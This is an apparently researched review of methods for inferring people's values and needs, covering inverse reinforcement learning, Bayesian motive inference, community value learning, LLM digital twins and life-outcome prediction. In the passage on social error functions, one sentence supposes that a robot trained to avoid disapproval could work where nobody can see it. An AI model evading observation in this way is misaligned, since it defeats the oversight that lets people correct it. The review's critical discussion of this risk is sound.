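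A machine using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. An assistant with that model could keep booking vaccinations after she was immune, and would have no reason to warn her about a colleague with flu.

The probabilities have to reflect causes, not just correlations. If Miriam has been vaccinated, she may be more likely to work in a hospital, where flu is common, but the vaccine did not cause that risk. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that a fuller version of the formula should be based on what would happen if someone brought about o without changing its causes.

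He also thinks an observer can reason in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. This inference is less secure. With the numbers above, her choice shows only that she values flu at less than about −8, because any stronger dislike would also outweigh a sore arm. Even that conclusion requires the observer to know what she believes about the vaccine. She might also have been vaccinated to protect a grandparent, or because her employer insisted. Inferences from one value to another are underdetermined, as are inferences from actions to values.

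The approach depends on how far human values form a rational structure. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience to support the idea that people calculate expected values in a common mental currency. But people could make such calculations when they choose and still have values that do not form a rational structure. The social security experiment suggests that some values do not, since it is hard to think of a deeper value that would explain why irrelevant digits change what chocolate is worth to someone. In other cases, such as the choice between the pyramids and the panda, a person may have no ranking for a machine to find.

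The formula also requires a figure for how much each outcome is worth in itself. De Font-Reaulx's examples of things people value include fast cars, national holidays and the preservation of the tiger. Some of these may be means to pleasure or status, but if someone values tigers for their own sake, it may be impossible to infer that from her other values.

The method therefore looks most reliable for threats such as scorpions and catastrophes, which endanger things that nearly everybody needs. It is less helpful when someone's values conflict. In an epidemic, for example, Miriam might have to give up some privacy for better protection, and a small error in the weights could reverse the prediction. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, so the method has not been tested on such conflicts.

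### Inferring how much people care about others

Laboratory games can rule out some explanations for a person's choice by keeping the options very simple. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people work out whether someone else is generous, selfish or spiteful. In their game, one player chose between two ways of splitting points with another player, who could not affect the result.

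The Utility Bayesian Model describes a chooser by the weights she gives to her own payoff and the other player's, and by how much she dislikes being behind ("envy") or ahead ("guilt"). It assigns probabilities to many possible combinations of these motives. After each choice, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the noisy rationality formula to calculate how likely the choice was under each combination.

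In an invented example, a player takes 5 points and leaves 1 for the other player instead of giving each of them 3. At a temperature of 1, a purely selfish person would make this choice with probability 0.88. Someone who cared equally about both players would make it with probability 0.50, since the total is 6 either way. An observer who initially considered the two descriptions equally likely would now assign a probability of 0.64 to the selfish one.

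In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer characters with fixed motives. The researchers scored each model by its total error in accounting for these predictions, so lower was better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811, a version that never learned scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058. If everyone made all 160 predictions, giving each answer a 50% chance would have scored about 9,200, so the last two models did worse than this. A better comparison is with more than 15,000 models that sorted people into a few types, the best of which scored about 8,470. This suggests that people judge one another's motives by degree, at least in this game. But the researchers fitted the model to the same predictions they scored it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

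In the second experiment, 73 students played one another, and nobody knew their true motives. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for how people value payoffs and chose one with seven adjustable numbers. About a third of the students appeared to put negative weight on the other player's payoff. The researchers report that 30 students with positive weights valued their own payoff about nine times as much as the other player's. But the weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5% of the total, a ratio of about three to one, so a few extreme players probably account for much of the higher figure.

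Motives were hard to infer even in a game with two options and payoffs from 1 to 5. To check the method, the researchers simulated players with known motives and tried to recover those motives from 60 choices each. The correlation between the true and recovered numbers averaged 0.63. It was 0.86 for concern for the other player and 0.83 for self-interest, but below 0.40 for two of the numbers that describe how reactions grow with the size of a payoff. A different formula, which measures payoffs as gains or losses from the middle value of 3, described 37 of the 73 students better than the winning formula did. The students also knew they might meet again, so some of their kind choices may have been strategic, and the model would count these as concern for others.

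### Inferring motives from a computer screen

Everyday life provides much more behaviour than a game, but researchers have far less control over what it means. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers motives from what a person does on a computer. It takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and an AI model turns them into short factual observations. In one example, a student asks a chatbot to improve her paper and then rejects the new version as pretentious. A language model looks for observations that recur or conflict and writes "insights" about the motives behind them, first for each day and then across several days.

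One observation can support several insights. If someone juggles administrative tasks and also volunteers for extra work, the system may infer that she takes on too much. If she juggles those tasks while important work is unfinished, it may infer that she is putting that work off by doing easier jobs. Unlike the Utility Bayesian Model, the system does not calculate how probable each motive is, so its inferences depend heavily on which observations the language model combines.

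Zhao and colleagues compared these insights with statements from an earlier system that mostly records facts and preferences. Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored higher than the earlier system's statements for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

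The participants themselves judged whether the insights were accurate, and one person in the later trial said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. But people may accept a statement because it is vague enough to fit almost anyone. A harder test would be to mix in insights about other participants and see whether people could pick out their own.

The researchers then used the insights to guide an AI assistant called Dawn. Another 12 people rated 140 proposed actions, half from Dawn and half from an assistant that had information only about the task. For a student writing a report, the other assistant offered an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between websites when she felt unsure of her work, and offered to divide the report into small steps with scheduled breaks. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing people's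 underlying needs, against 3.84 for the other assistant's, and both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The participants judged for themselves what their needs were, and those needs may have little to do with avoiding serious harm.

Some of the errors came from a lack of data. The system observed one student only during spring break, and she felt its insights described who she was that week. More screenshots could correct this, but they might not have helped with another participant, who often cooked with friends. The system described his cooking as being in tension with his research and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the tension but did not think it was bad for him. He could be a man who wants to do research and gets distracted, or one who wants both his research and his evenings with friends, and his behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. If Armstrong and Mindermann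 are right, a longer record of his behaviour would not be enough to decide between them.

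## Can an agent learn a community's values by observing it or taking part in it?

A community is harder to model than one person because its members may agree on what "comfort" means and still disagree about how much it matters. Some researchers have built systems that learn a group's values from records of its members' choices. Others argue that an agent must live among people, as a child does, to acquire their values.

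### Shared meanings, different priorities

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, describe a society's values in two layers. The first is the meaning of each value, which they assume everyone shares. A function gives every option a score for each value, so the faster of two trains scores higher for time. The second layer is a small number of groups, each of which gives the values different weights:

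worth of an option = w₁ × (score for value 1) + w₂ × (score for value 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. Suppose an express train scores −1 for time and −3 for cost, while a slow train scores −3 for time and −1 for cost. A traveller who gives time a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3 values the express at −1.6 and the slow train at −2.4, so she takes the express. Someone with the weights reversed takes the slow train, even though both travellers agree on which train is faster and which is cheaper.

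The system learns from two sets of comparisons. One set records which of two options does better on a particular value, and the other records which option each person chose. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts with random scoring functions and random weights for several groups.
2. It puts each person in the group whose weights best match her choices.
3. It adjusts the weights and scoring functions to match the choices better, but gives priority to the comparisons about what each value means.
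4. It repeats the last two steps many times. Now and then it adds or removes a group at random, so that it does not settle too early on a poor answer.

Since adding groups nearly always improves the fit, the researchers also reward solutions whose groups differ from one another. They score each solution by dividing the disagreement between its two most similar groups by the share of choices the model gets wrong.

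They tried this on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the choices, and dividing people into three groups matched 84.5%. Two groups did best on the researchers' own formula, but they chose three because two barely improved the fit. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost entirely about comfort, a group of 88 cared mostly about time, and a group of 38 cared about cost.

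The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group and only 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as in the sample. These patterns suggest that the groups are not arbitrary, but they may reflect circumstances more than values, since the same person might choose a fast trip when her employer pays and a cheap one when she pays for herself.

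The travellers also never said what they meant by comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where this rule gave no answer, they let the algorithm determine which journey was more comfortable. The single set of weights gave comfort almost all the weight, and the researchers suspect that the algorithm exploited this freedom. "Comfort" may therefore have become partly a label for whatever predicted people's choices.

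An ordinary reward model that did not represent values or groups matched 96.4% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this to mean that people's wants are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept a worse fit in order to explain the choices. But if one function can fit all 388 travellers, some of the differences between the groups may come from the restrictions on their model. This is uncertain because each traveller compared different journeys, so a flexible model could have memorised some of the answers.

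### The right routes for the wrong reasons

In a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) study sequences of actions, such as a whole drive across a city. They first learn the meaning of each value from preferences, given as graded comparisons such as how much better one drive is than another at saving fuel. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that would explain one agent's behaviour. All the agents were simulated, so the researchers knew the true weights and could check their results against them.

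In a simulated fire, agents weighed professional practice against saving lives at any risk, and the algorithm recovered their weights to within about 0.002. On a map of Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the drivers' routes but got some of the weights wrong. For one driver, whose true weights were 0.67 for efficiency, 0.33 for comfort and 0 for sustainability, it inferred 0.447, 0.405 and 0.148. Roads that save time on this map also tend to save fuel, so a driver who values efficiency chooses much the same routes as one who values sustainability. If the city opened a slow road that saved fuel, the algorithm would overestimate its appeal to this driver.

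The simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumed, which real drivers would not. Both studies also assume that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work.

### An experiment on altruism

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether agents could learn different degrees of altruism from two cultural groups. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook as much onion soup as possible. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the player in the next kitchen had to walk further and kept asking for help. The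 participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left her less time to cook. Participants did not know that the other player was a computer program.

Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within each group. In the second round the players changed sides, and a randomly chosen half met a program that gave them onions. Those players were about twice as generous in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. By then the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

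The researchers trained the agents on 2,958 first-round trips in which a player carried an onion. The player gave the onion away in only 476 of them. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to derive a reward function for each group. On a scale where an onion in the agent's own pot was worth 1, the agent trained on Latino players valued an onion in the other player's hands at 0.27, and the agent trained on White players valued it at 0.08.

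Oliveira and colleagues then applied the same reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training. The function learned from Latino players favoured sharing more strongly in all six. In a harder transfer test, one agent started with 5 units of money and another with 2, and both had expenses to pay. At each of 100 steps, the first agent could either keep its money or donate 1 unit. It donated more often when trained on Latino players.

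This second result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers matched onions to money by hand and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08, so the agent did not have to recognise that the two situations were alike. After that, it would have been surprising if the other agent had donated more. The researchers did not ask people to play the donation game either, so it is unclear whether Latino participants would have given more. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local gift-giving tradition.

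The agents may also have learned partly from a difference between men and women. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but they sorted the agents' training data only by cultural group and by whether the player shared.

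Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that he expects the method to scale as the amount and variety of data about a culture increase. According to the university, the method still needs testing with more groups, competing values and more complicated problems.

### The case for taking part

The team took its inspiration from children. According to *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, an article from I-LABS, the university's institute for research on learning, an earlier study found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than children from other cultures. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, says that parents show children sharing and caring in general rather than drilling them in one task.

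The agents' training resembled this only in part. A toddler who shares her food has been hungry herself, and she notices whether her parents are pleased. The adults in the experiment also became more generous after somebody had helped them, whereas the agents had only records of other people's games. Some researchers think this difference matters a great deal, because values can only be acquired by taking part in social life. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

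1. People judge many situations by feeling. A flash of liking or disgust comes first, and the reasons often come later.
2. They pass these judgements on through faces, gestures and tone of voice as well as words.
3. Children build new values on old ones. A child who wants her father's approval can learn to share, and once she has shared and got nothing back, she has some idea of what fairness is for.
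4. An agent with no feelings and no place in a group lacks the early layers, so it has nothing to build the later ones on.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt supports the first step, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that their weighted sums may not resemble how people reach moral judgements. But the first three steps describe how people learn, and the fourth follows only if there is no other way to learn. A machine might reach the same judgements in a different way, just as a calculator adds correctly without having learned to count as people do.

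The more modest claim that taking part produces better evidence is easier to defend. An agent that only watched the driver in Shanghai could not tell whether she wanted to save time or fuel. If it could offer her a slow route that saved fuel, her answer would help it find out.

One proposal for robots relies on the second step of the argument. Engineers would give the robot a "social error function" instead of a list of rules for acceptable behaviour. The function would measure the gap between what the robot did and what the people around it wanted, using their words, expressions and tone of voice. A robot that vacuumed during a phone call, for example, would get angry looks and learn to wait. The robot would not need a humanlike body, since people can react even to a voice or a single mechanical arm.

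A robot trained to avoid disapproval could avoid it just as well by working where nobody can see it. Polite people may also hide their irritation, and a robot that tries to please a group could adopt customs that harm some members.

### Mammalian emotions and social instincts

If later values depend on earlier ones, engineers might build in the earliest ones and let the agent learn the rest. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of cultural evolution. The mammalian part includes attachment, anger, playfulness and distress at loss. They suggest that an agent start with a rough model of these emotions and refine it by observing people.

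They discuss a household robot that correctly works out that the family's pet is nutritious and cooks it, because it doesn't know the family loves the animal. If the robot started by assuming that mammals form attachments, it would need far less evidence to see its mistake. Assumptions about mammalian values would give the robot a prior and some of the normative assumptions that it cannot get from behaviour alone.

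Mammalian emotions would not supply all of a community's values. Sarma and Hay point out that the same farm animal may be both a companion and a source of food, and attachment to the animal does not determine which matters more. Mammals are also territorial and aggressive, so somebody has to decide which emotions the agent should have and which it should only recognise in others. Sarma and Hay propose a framework for research and do not test it.

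Another option is to copy people's need to belong. People are very sensitive to rejection, which helps explain how different societies can raise similar babies to hold very different values. A machine with a built-in desire for approval might be just as adaptable. But its values would then depend on the people around it, and people with much the same social instincts still come into conflict.

### Could written records be enough?

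Sarma and Hay also imagine an agent with mammalian emotions that studies all of the world's digitised literature and cinema, along with internet news. They expect its values to gradually become more like those of human society. Someone who thinks records are sufficient could go further and leave out the built-in emotions. People who took part in social life have written about grief, jealousy and shame for thousands of years, and films preserve their faces and voices. On this view, the agent can learn from these records without repeating the experiences itself.

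A historian can learn what the Romans considered honourable without having lived among them. But she has felt shame, and a defender of participation would say that she relies on that experience to understand what she reads. Records also leave gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, such as how close to stand to a stranger, and some communities write very little about themselves.

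An experiment could compare the two views in a community whose customs are poorly documented. One agent would study everything its members had written and filmed. A second, otherwise identical agent would live among them for several months and respond to their reactions. Both would then predict how members would judge situations new to both agents, and researchers would compare the predictions with members' judgements, collected separately. Repeating the test on agents with and without built-in social emotions would show whether those emotions affected the predictions.

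If the second agent did better, the researchers could investigate why by training a third agent on a complete log of what the second one did, saw and heard. If the third did equally well, the advantage would come from the information that participation produced, and a sufficiently detailed record could replace participation. This outcome seems likely for ordinary software, since a program that receives the same data in the same order can learn the same things. The researchers would then need to find out whether the records people already keep contain enough of that information.

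### What people do, approve of and benefit from

These methods differ in what they learn. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a group does. In the cooking game, players kept the onion on 84% of recorded trips, but they may still have admired anyone who gave one away. Oliveira and colleagues use "values" for both tendencies in behaviour and what people hold important, and they say further research should check whether such a model reflects the values a group actually holds. Researchers could begin by asking the players what they thought of someone who never shared.

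A social error function comes closer to what a group approves of, but a group can approve of unjust things. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could learn a community's prejudices, as children do when they watch adults, and suggest filters to stop it from learning or acting on anything discriminatory or illegal. These filters need a standard that does not come only from the behaviour the agent observes, because in a prejudiced community that behaviour will reflect the prejudice.

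An agent can learn what a group values without learning what would be good for the group, because people can need things they have never thought of. If a village's well were slowly poisoning everyone who drank from it, an agent that had lived there for years could describe the villagers' habits and opinions correctly and still recommend the well. It would have to test the water to find out that they need a different one.

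## How well do language models predict particular people?

To create a digital twin, researchers give a language model one person's data and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, they don't have to assume how people turn their wants into actions, because the model works from what people have said about themselves. Early studies suggested that twins could reproduce people's answers almost as well as people reproduce their own, but later tests found that twins often miss what distinguishes one person from another.

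### How researchers build and score a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 American adults, who each spent about two and a half hours answering questions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Participants answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. Some of the questions came from classic experiments on judgement, and 40 asked whether they would buy a product at a given price.
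2. The researchers held back the answers to the experiments and the shopping questions, and turned the rest into a long text.
3. A language model received this text, a held-back question and an instruction to answer as the person would.
4. The researchers compared the model's answer with the person's.
5. A few weeks later, participants answered the held-back questions again. This gave the researchers a measure of test-retest consistency, which is how far people repeat their own answers.

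The model itself stays the same for everybody, and only the text changes. For a question with a numerical scale, the score is:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's) ÷ (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

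The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, while participants reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. Toubia and colleagues therefore report that the twins reached about 88% of test-retest consistency. Random answers scored 59.2%, since even a random answer is often fairly close on a short scale. The twins' accuracy was thus only a little more than halfway from random guessing to people's own consistency.

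The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. In one question, participants could take a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected more personal material for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the twins run on Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic.

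For the survey, the researchers counted only exact matches. Random guessing matched 35% of people's answers, and choosing the most common answer for everybody matched 59.3%. Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age, race and political party, did little better, at 60.4%. Twins with the interviews reached 69.4%, and adding other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. The twins with the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is strong evidence that they used information about the individual.

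Some of this success needed little insight. Interviewees had already given the answer to about one in ten scored questions, even after the researchers removed questions that closely resembled the interviewer's. For about four in ten, their interviews gave the model a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the games, where players decided how much to share, trust or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the best-informed twins and 0.28 for a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The twins' choices were too close to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express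 without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns part of it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

A twin that can fill gaps in a survey may still fail on a new subject. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share a particular news article. The researchers compared twins that had all 500 earlier answers with simpler alternatives:

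| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding the other 486 answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation, which measures whether twins give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers to the same question, improved with more data. But it was still only 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, and Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did worse.

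The researchers identified five systematic distortions:

- Twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to the answers of the people they represented.
- They rely on stereotypes. Twins with all 500 answers responded much like twins that had only the demographic facts.
- They represent some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.
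- They lean towards certain opinions. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- They are too rational and know too much. Twins tended to know every correct answer in quizzes on which people made mistakes.

Famous experiments are a poor test of the last problem, because a language model's training data may describe them. For example, people often stick with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed.

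### Why both sets of figures can hold

Suppose five people answer 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model predicts 4 for all of them. It is off by 1 point for two people, so its average error is 0.4. The scale has a range of 4, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. Yet because the model predicts the same answer for everyone, it does not distinguish between them, and its predictions have no correlation with their answers.

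Suppose the same people answer again a few weeks later and give 4, 3, 5, 3 and 5. Their accuracy in reproducing their own answers is also 0.90, so predicting 4 for everyone would reach 100% of test-retest consistency. But the correlation between their two sets of answers is about 0.71, because the people who gave the highest and lowest answers the first time did so again.

Predictions can also be inaccurate but perfectly correlated with people's answers. Predictions of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 would each be wrong by 1 point, giving an accuracy of only 0.75, but their correlation with the original answers would be 1. Personal data can therefore help a model rank people without bringing its predictions much closer to their answers. When Peng and colleagues asked people how little control they felt they had, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892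 to 0.907.

The meaning of a correlation also depends on which scores are compared. In Park and colleagues' study, the predictions of twins given only demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with participants' personality scores, yet their average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. The researchers appear to have calculated this correlation for each participant across five traits. The average participant in Twin-2K-500 scored 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism, so a model that gave everybody those scores would usually put the two traits in the right order. Peng and colleagues instead compared different people's answers to the same question, and predicting the average for everyone cannot capture how those answers differ.

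### What twins miss about a person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much twins capture beyond such averages. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific reaction + noise

The item mean is the average answer that people give to one question. Suppose the item mean for a question about hiring by algorithm is 3.4. Grace tends to answer 0.3 points above average on most questions, but she dislikes such hiring and would consistently answer this question 1.2 points lower than that tendency suggests. On the day of the survey, she happens to be 0.5 points more negative than usual, so her answer is 3.4 + 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.

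Because the Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from noise. About 61% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer to each question was stable, and the remaining 39% was noise. General tendencies accounted for only 6 of the 61 percentage points, and question-specific reactions accounted for the other 55.

The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so much of what the twins missed was predictable. But earlier answers cannot replace a twin for questions a participant has never been asked.

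Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with the item mean in four datasets, and the item mean was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, the item mean reached 92.6% of test-retest consistency and the twins reached 89.0%. The item mean has an advantage because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which a company asking a new question would not have. The result still shows that a twin can score close to 90% of test-retest consistency without capturing much about the individual.

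A twin might fail to predict Grace's reaction because her data contain no hint of it, or because the model doesn't use the hints they contain. To test which, the researchers gave the same personal data to ridge regression, a simple statistical method. In Twin-2K-500, the regression accounted for 15.4% of the variance in deviations, while the twins accounted for 5.3%. The data therefore contained useful information that the language model did not use, although the regression had also learned from other participants' answers to each question.

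Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, did not solve this problem. In the 19 new studies, fine-tuning on human answers raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the twins matched individual people less well. The question-specific part that they recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance in deviations to 1.7%, and in Twin-2K-500 it fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

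Fine-tuning does not always make digital twins worse. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the test questions, and it matched 75.2% of answers when it also had each person's interview and survey data. The same training with only demographic facts gave 62.2%, so the better model must have used information about each person beyond demographics.

### When personal data help

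Digital twins do best when a new question resembles one the person has already answered. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. Knowing people's political party and ideology helps a lot in predicting which policies they support, but very little in predicting how they judge a gamble.

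The best results so far for telling people apart come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey on subjects such as work, family and household equipment. It tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' new studies. The results may be this good because many facts in such a survey depend on one another, as when someone's job limits what she is likely to earn.

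In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) varied which personal data the model received when it answered a personality questionnaire. Selected answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the data, but demographic facts alone worked much less well. On the experiments from Twin-2K-500, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, even with several newer models.

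Giving a model more of a person's writing does not always improve its predictions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as the writers would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. GPT-4 could usually give suitable answers when it received someone's personality scores directly, so its main difficulty was probably inferring personality from the posts.

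Twins can also predict a group's behaviour accurately without usefully predicting how its members differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-examined 12 comparisons from Twin-2K-500. In one, people's choices depended on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses. The twins showed an effect of similar size, but among people who had read the same description, the correlation between the twins' choices and the humans' was 0.003. The median correlation across the comparisons was 0.028. Even at the highest correlation, 0.26, using twins would at best improve an experiment's precision as much as adding about 7% more participants.

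### Newer models

Many of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Twin-2K-500 mainly used GPT-4.1-mini, and Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Models seem to have improved moderately since then. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that in an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o, twins with interviews and survey answers reached 86% of test-retest consistency. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 work out at about 92%, though changes in how the researchers scored the answers could explain some of the increase.

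With Claude Opus 5.5, the best-informed twins' answers also agreed more often with those of the person they represented (73%) than with those of a simulation that had no personal data (64%). This reverses the first distortion that Peng and colleagues list. The model and the questions had both changed, so either could explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.4, found that newer models improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people an experiment needed.

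None of these researchers has tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes or reported twins that use GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The ridge regression suggests that personal data could be used better, and a newer model might do so. But even a newer model could not predict the noise, and it would still struggle with questions unrelated to a person's data.

### What survey answers reveal about needs and values

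Even a perfect score would show only that a twin gives the same answers as the person. Someone who is mistaken about her own values will probably repeat the mistake in both surveys, and her twin will get a perfect score by repeating it too. The results of the games are a reason for caution, because the interviews helped to predict what people said about themselves but not how they behaved when money was at stake.

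Survey answers also tend to leave out people's reasons. Twins could correctly predict that two people will refuse the vaccine without showing that one distrusts doctors and the other thinks it is worse to die from something she chose to take than from an illness. A change in a person's answer, which Ahn and colleagues treat as noise, may show that she has no settled view, and a confident prediction would hide this.

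Surveys can provide evidence about needs that people know they have, such as a need for money or company. They work less well for needs that people don't know about, such as an undiagnosed diabetic's need for insulin, because people leave these out of their answers and an accurate digital twin will too. Peng and colleagues' finding about education and income is also worrying, because twins were less accurate for poorer people, who are more likely to have unmet needs. Park and colleagues found that richer personal data reduced these gaps in accuracy.

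Some of the twins' errors might make them better advisers. In the vaccine question, the vaccine lowers the risk of death for anyone who would otherwise catch the flu. Nearly all the twins took it, and so mispredicted the choices of more than 40% of participants. A doctor might still think the twins chose what was best for patients' health.

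## How far ahead can a person's life be predicted?

A digital twin predicts how someone would answer a question today. Meeting people's needs often requires predicting further ahead. For example, a child who will be failing at school at 15 needs help before then. Researchers have tried to predict such outcomes from surveys and government records, but have mostly found it very difficult.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

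The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand American children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers collected data on each family at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and later the children themselves, and tested the children's cognitive development.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, 160 teams used data on children up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades. The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for about half the families and scored their predictions on other families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* that the best prediction of grades had an R-squared of 0.19, where 0 is no better than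 guessing the average, even though the teams had 12,942 variables. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* that the best entries did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

### Treating a life as a text

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argued that more detailed data give a different picture. Their model, life2vec, uses Danish government registers and works as follows:

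1. The researchers turn each record into a short "sentence" of coded words. A month's pay, for example, becomes a sentence with codes for the job, the industry and the level of income, and a hospital visit becomes one with a code for the diagnosis.
2. They put each person's sentences in order, with dates and ages, to make a sequence that covers 2008 to 2015.
3. The model learns general patterns by filling in hidden words and by telling whether a sequence is in the right order.
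4. The researchers then train it to answer a particular question, such as whether a person will die within the next four years.

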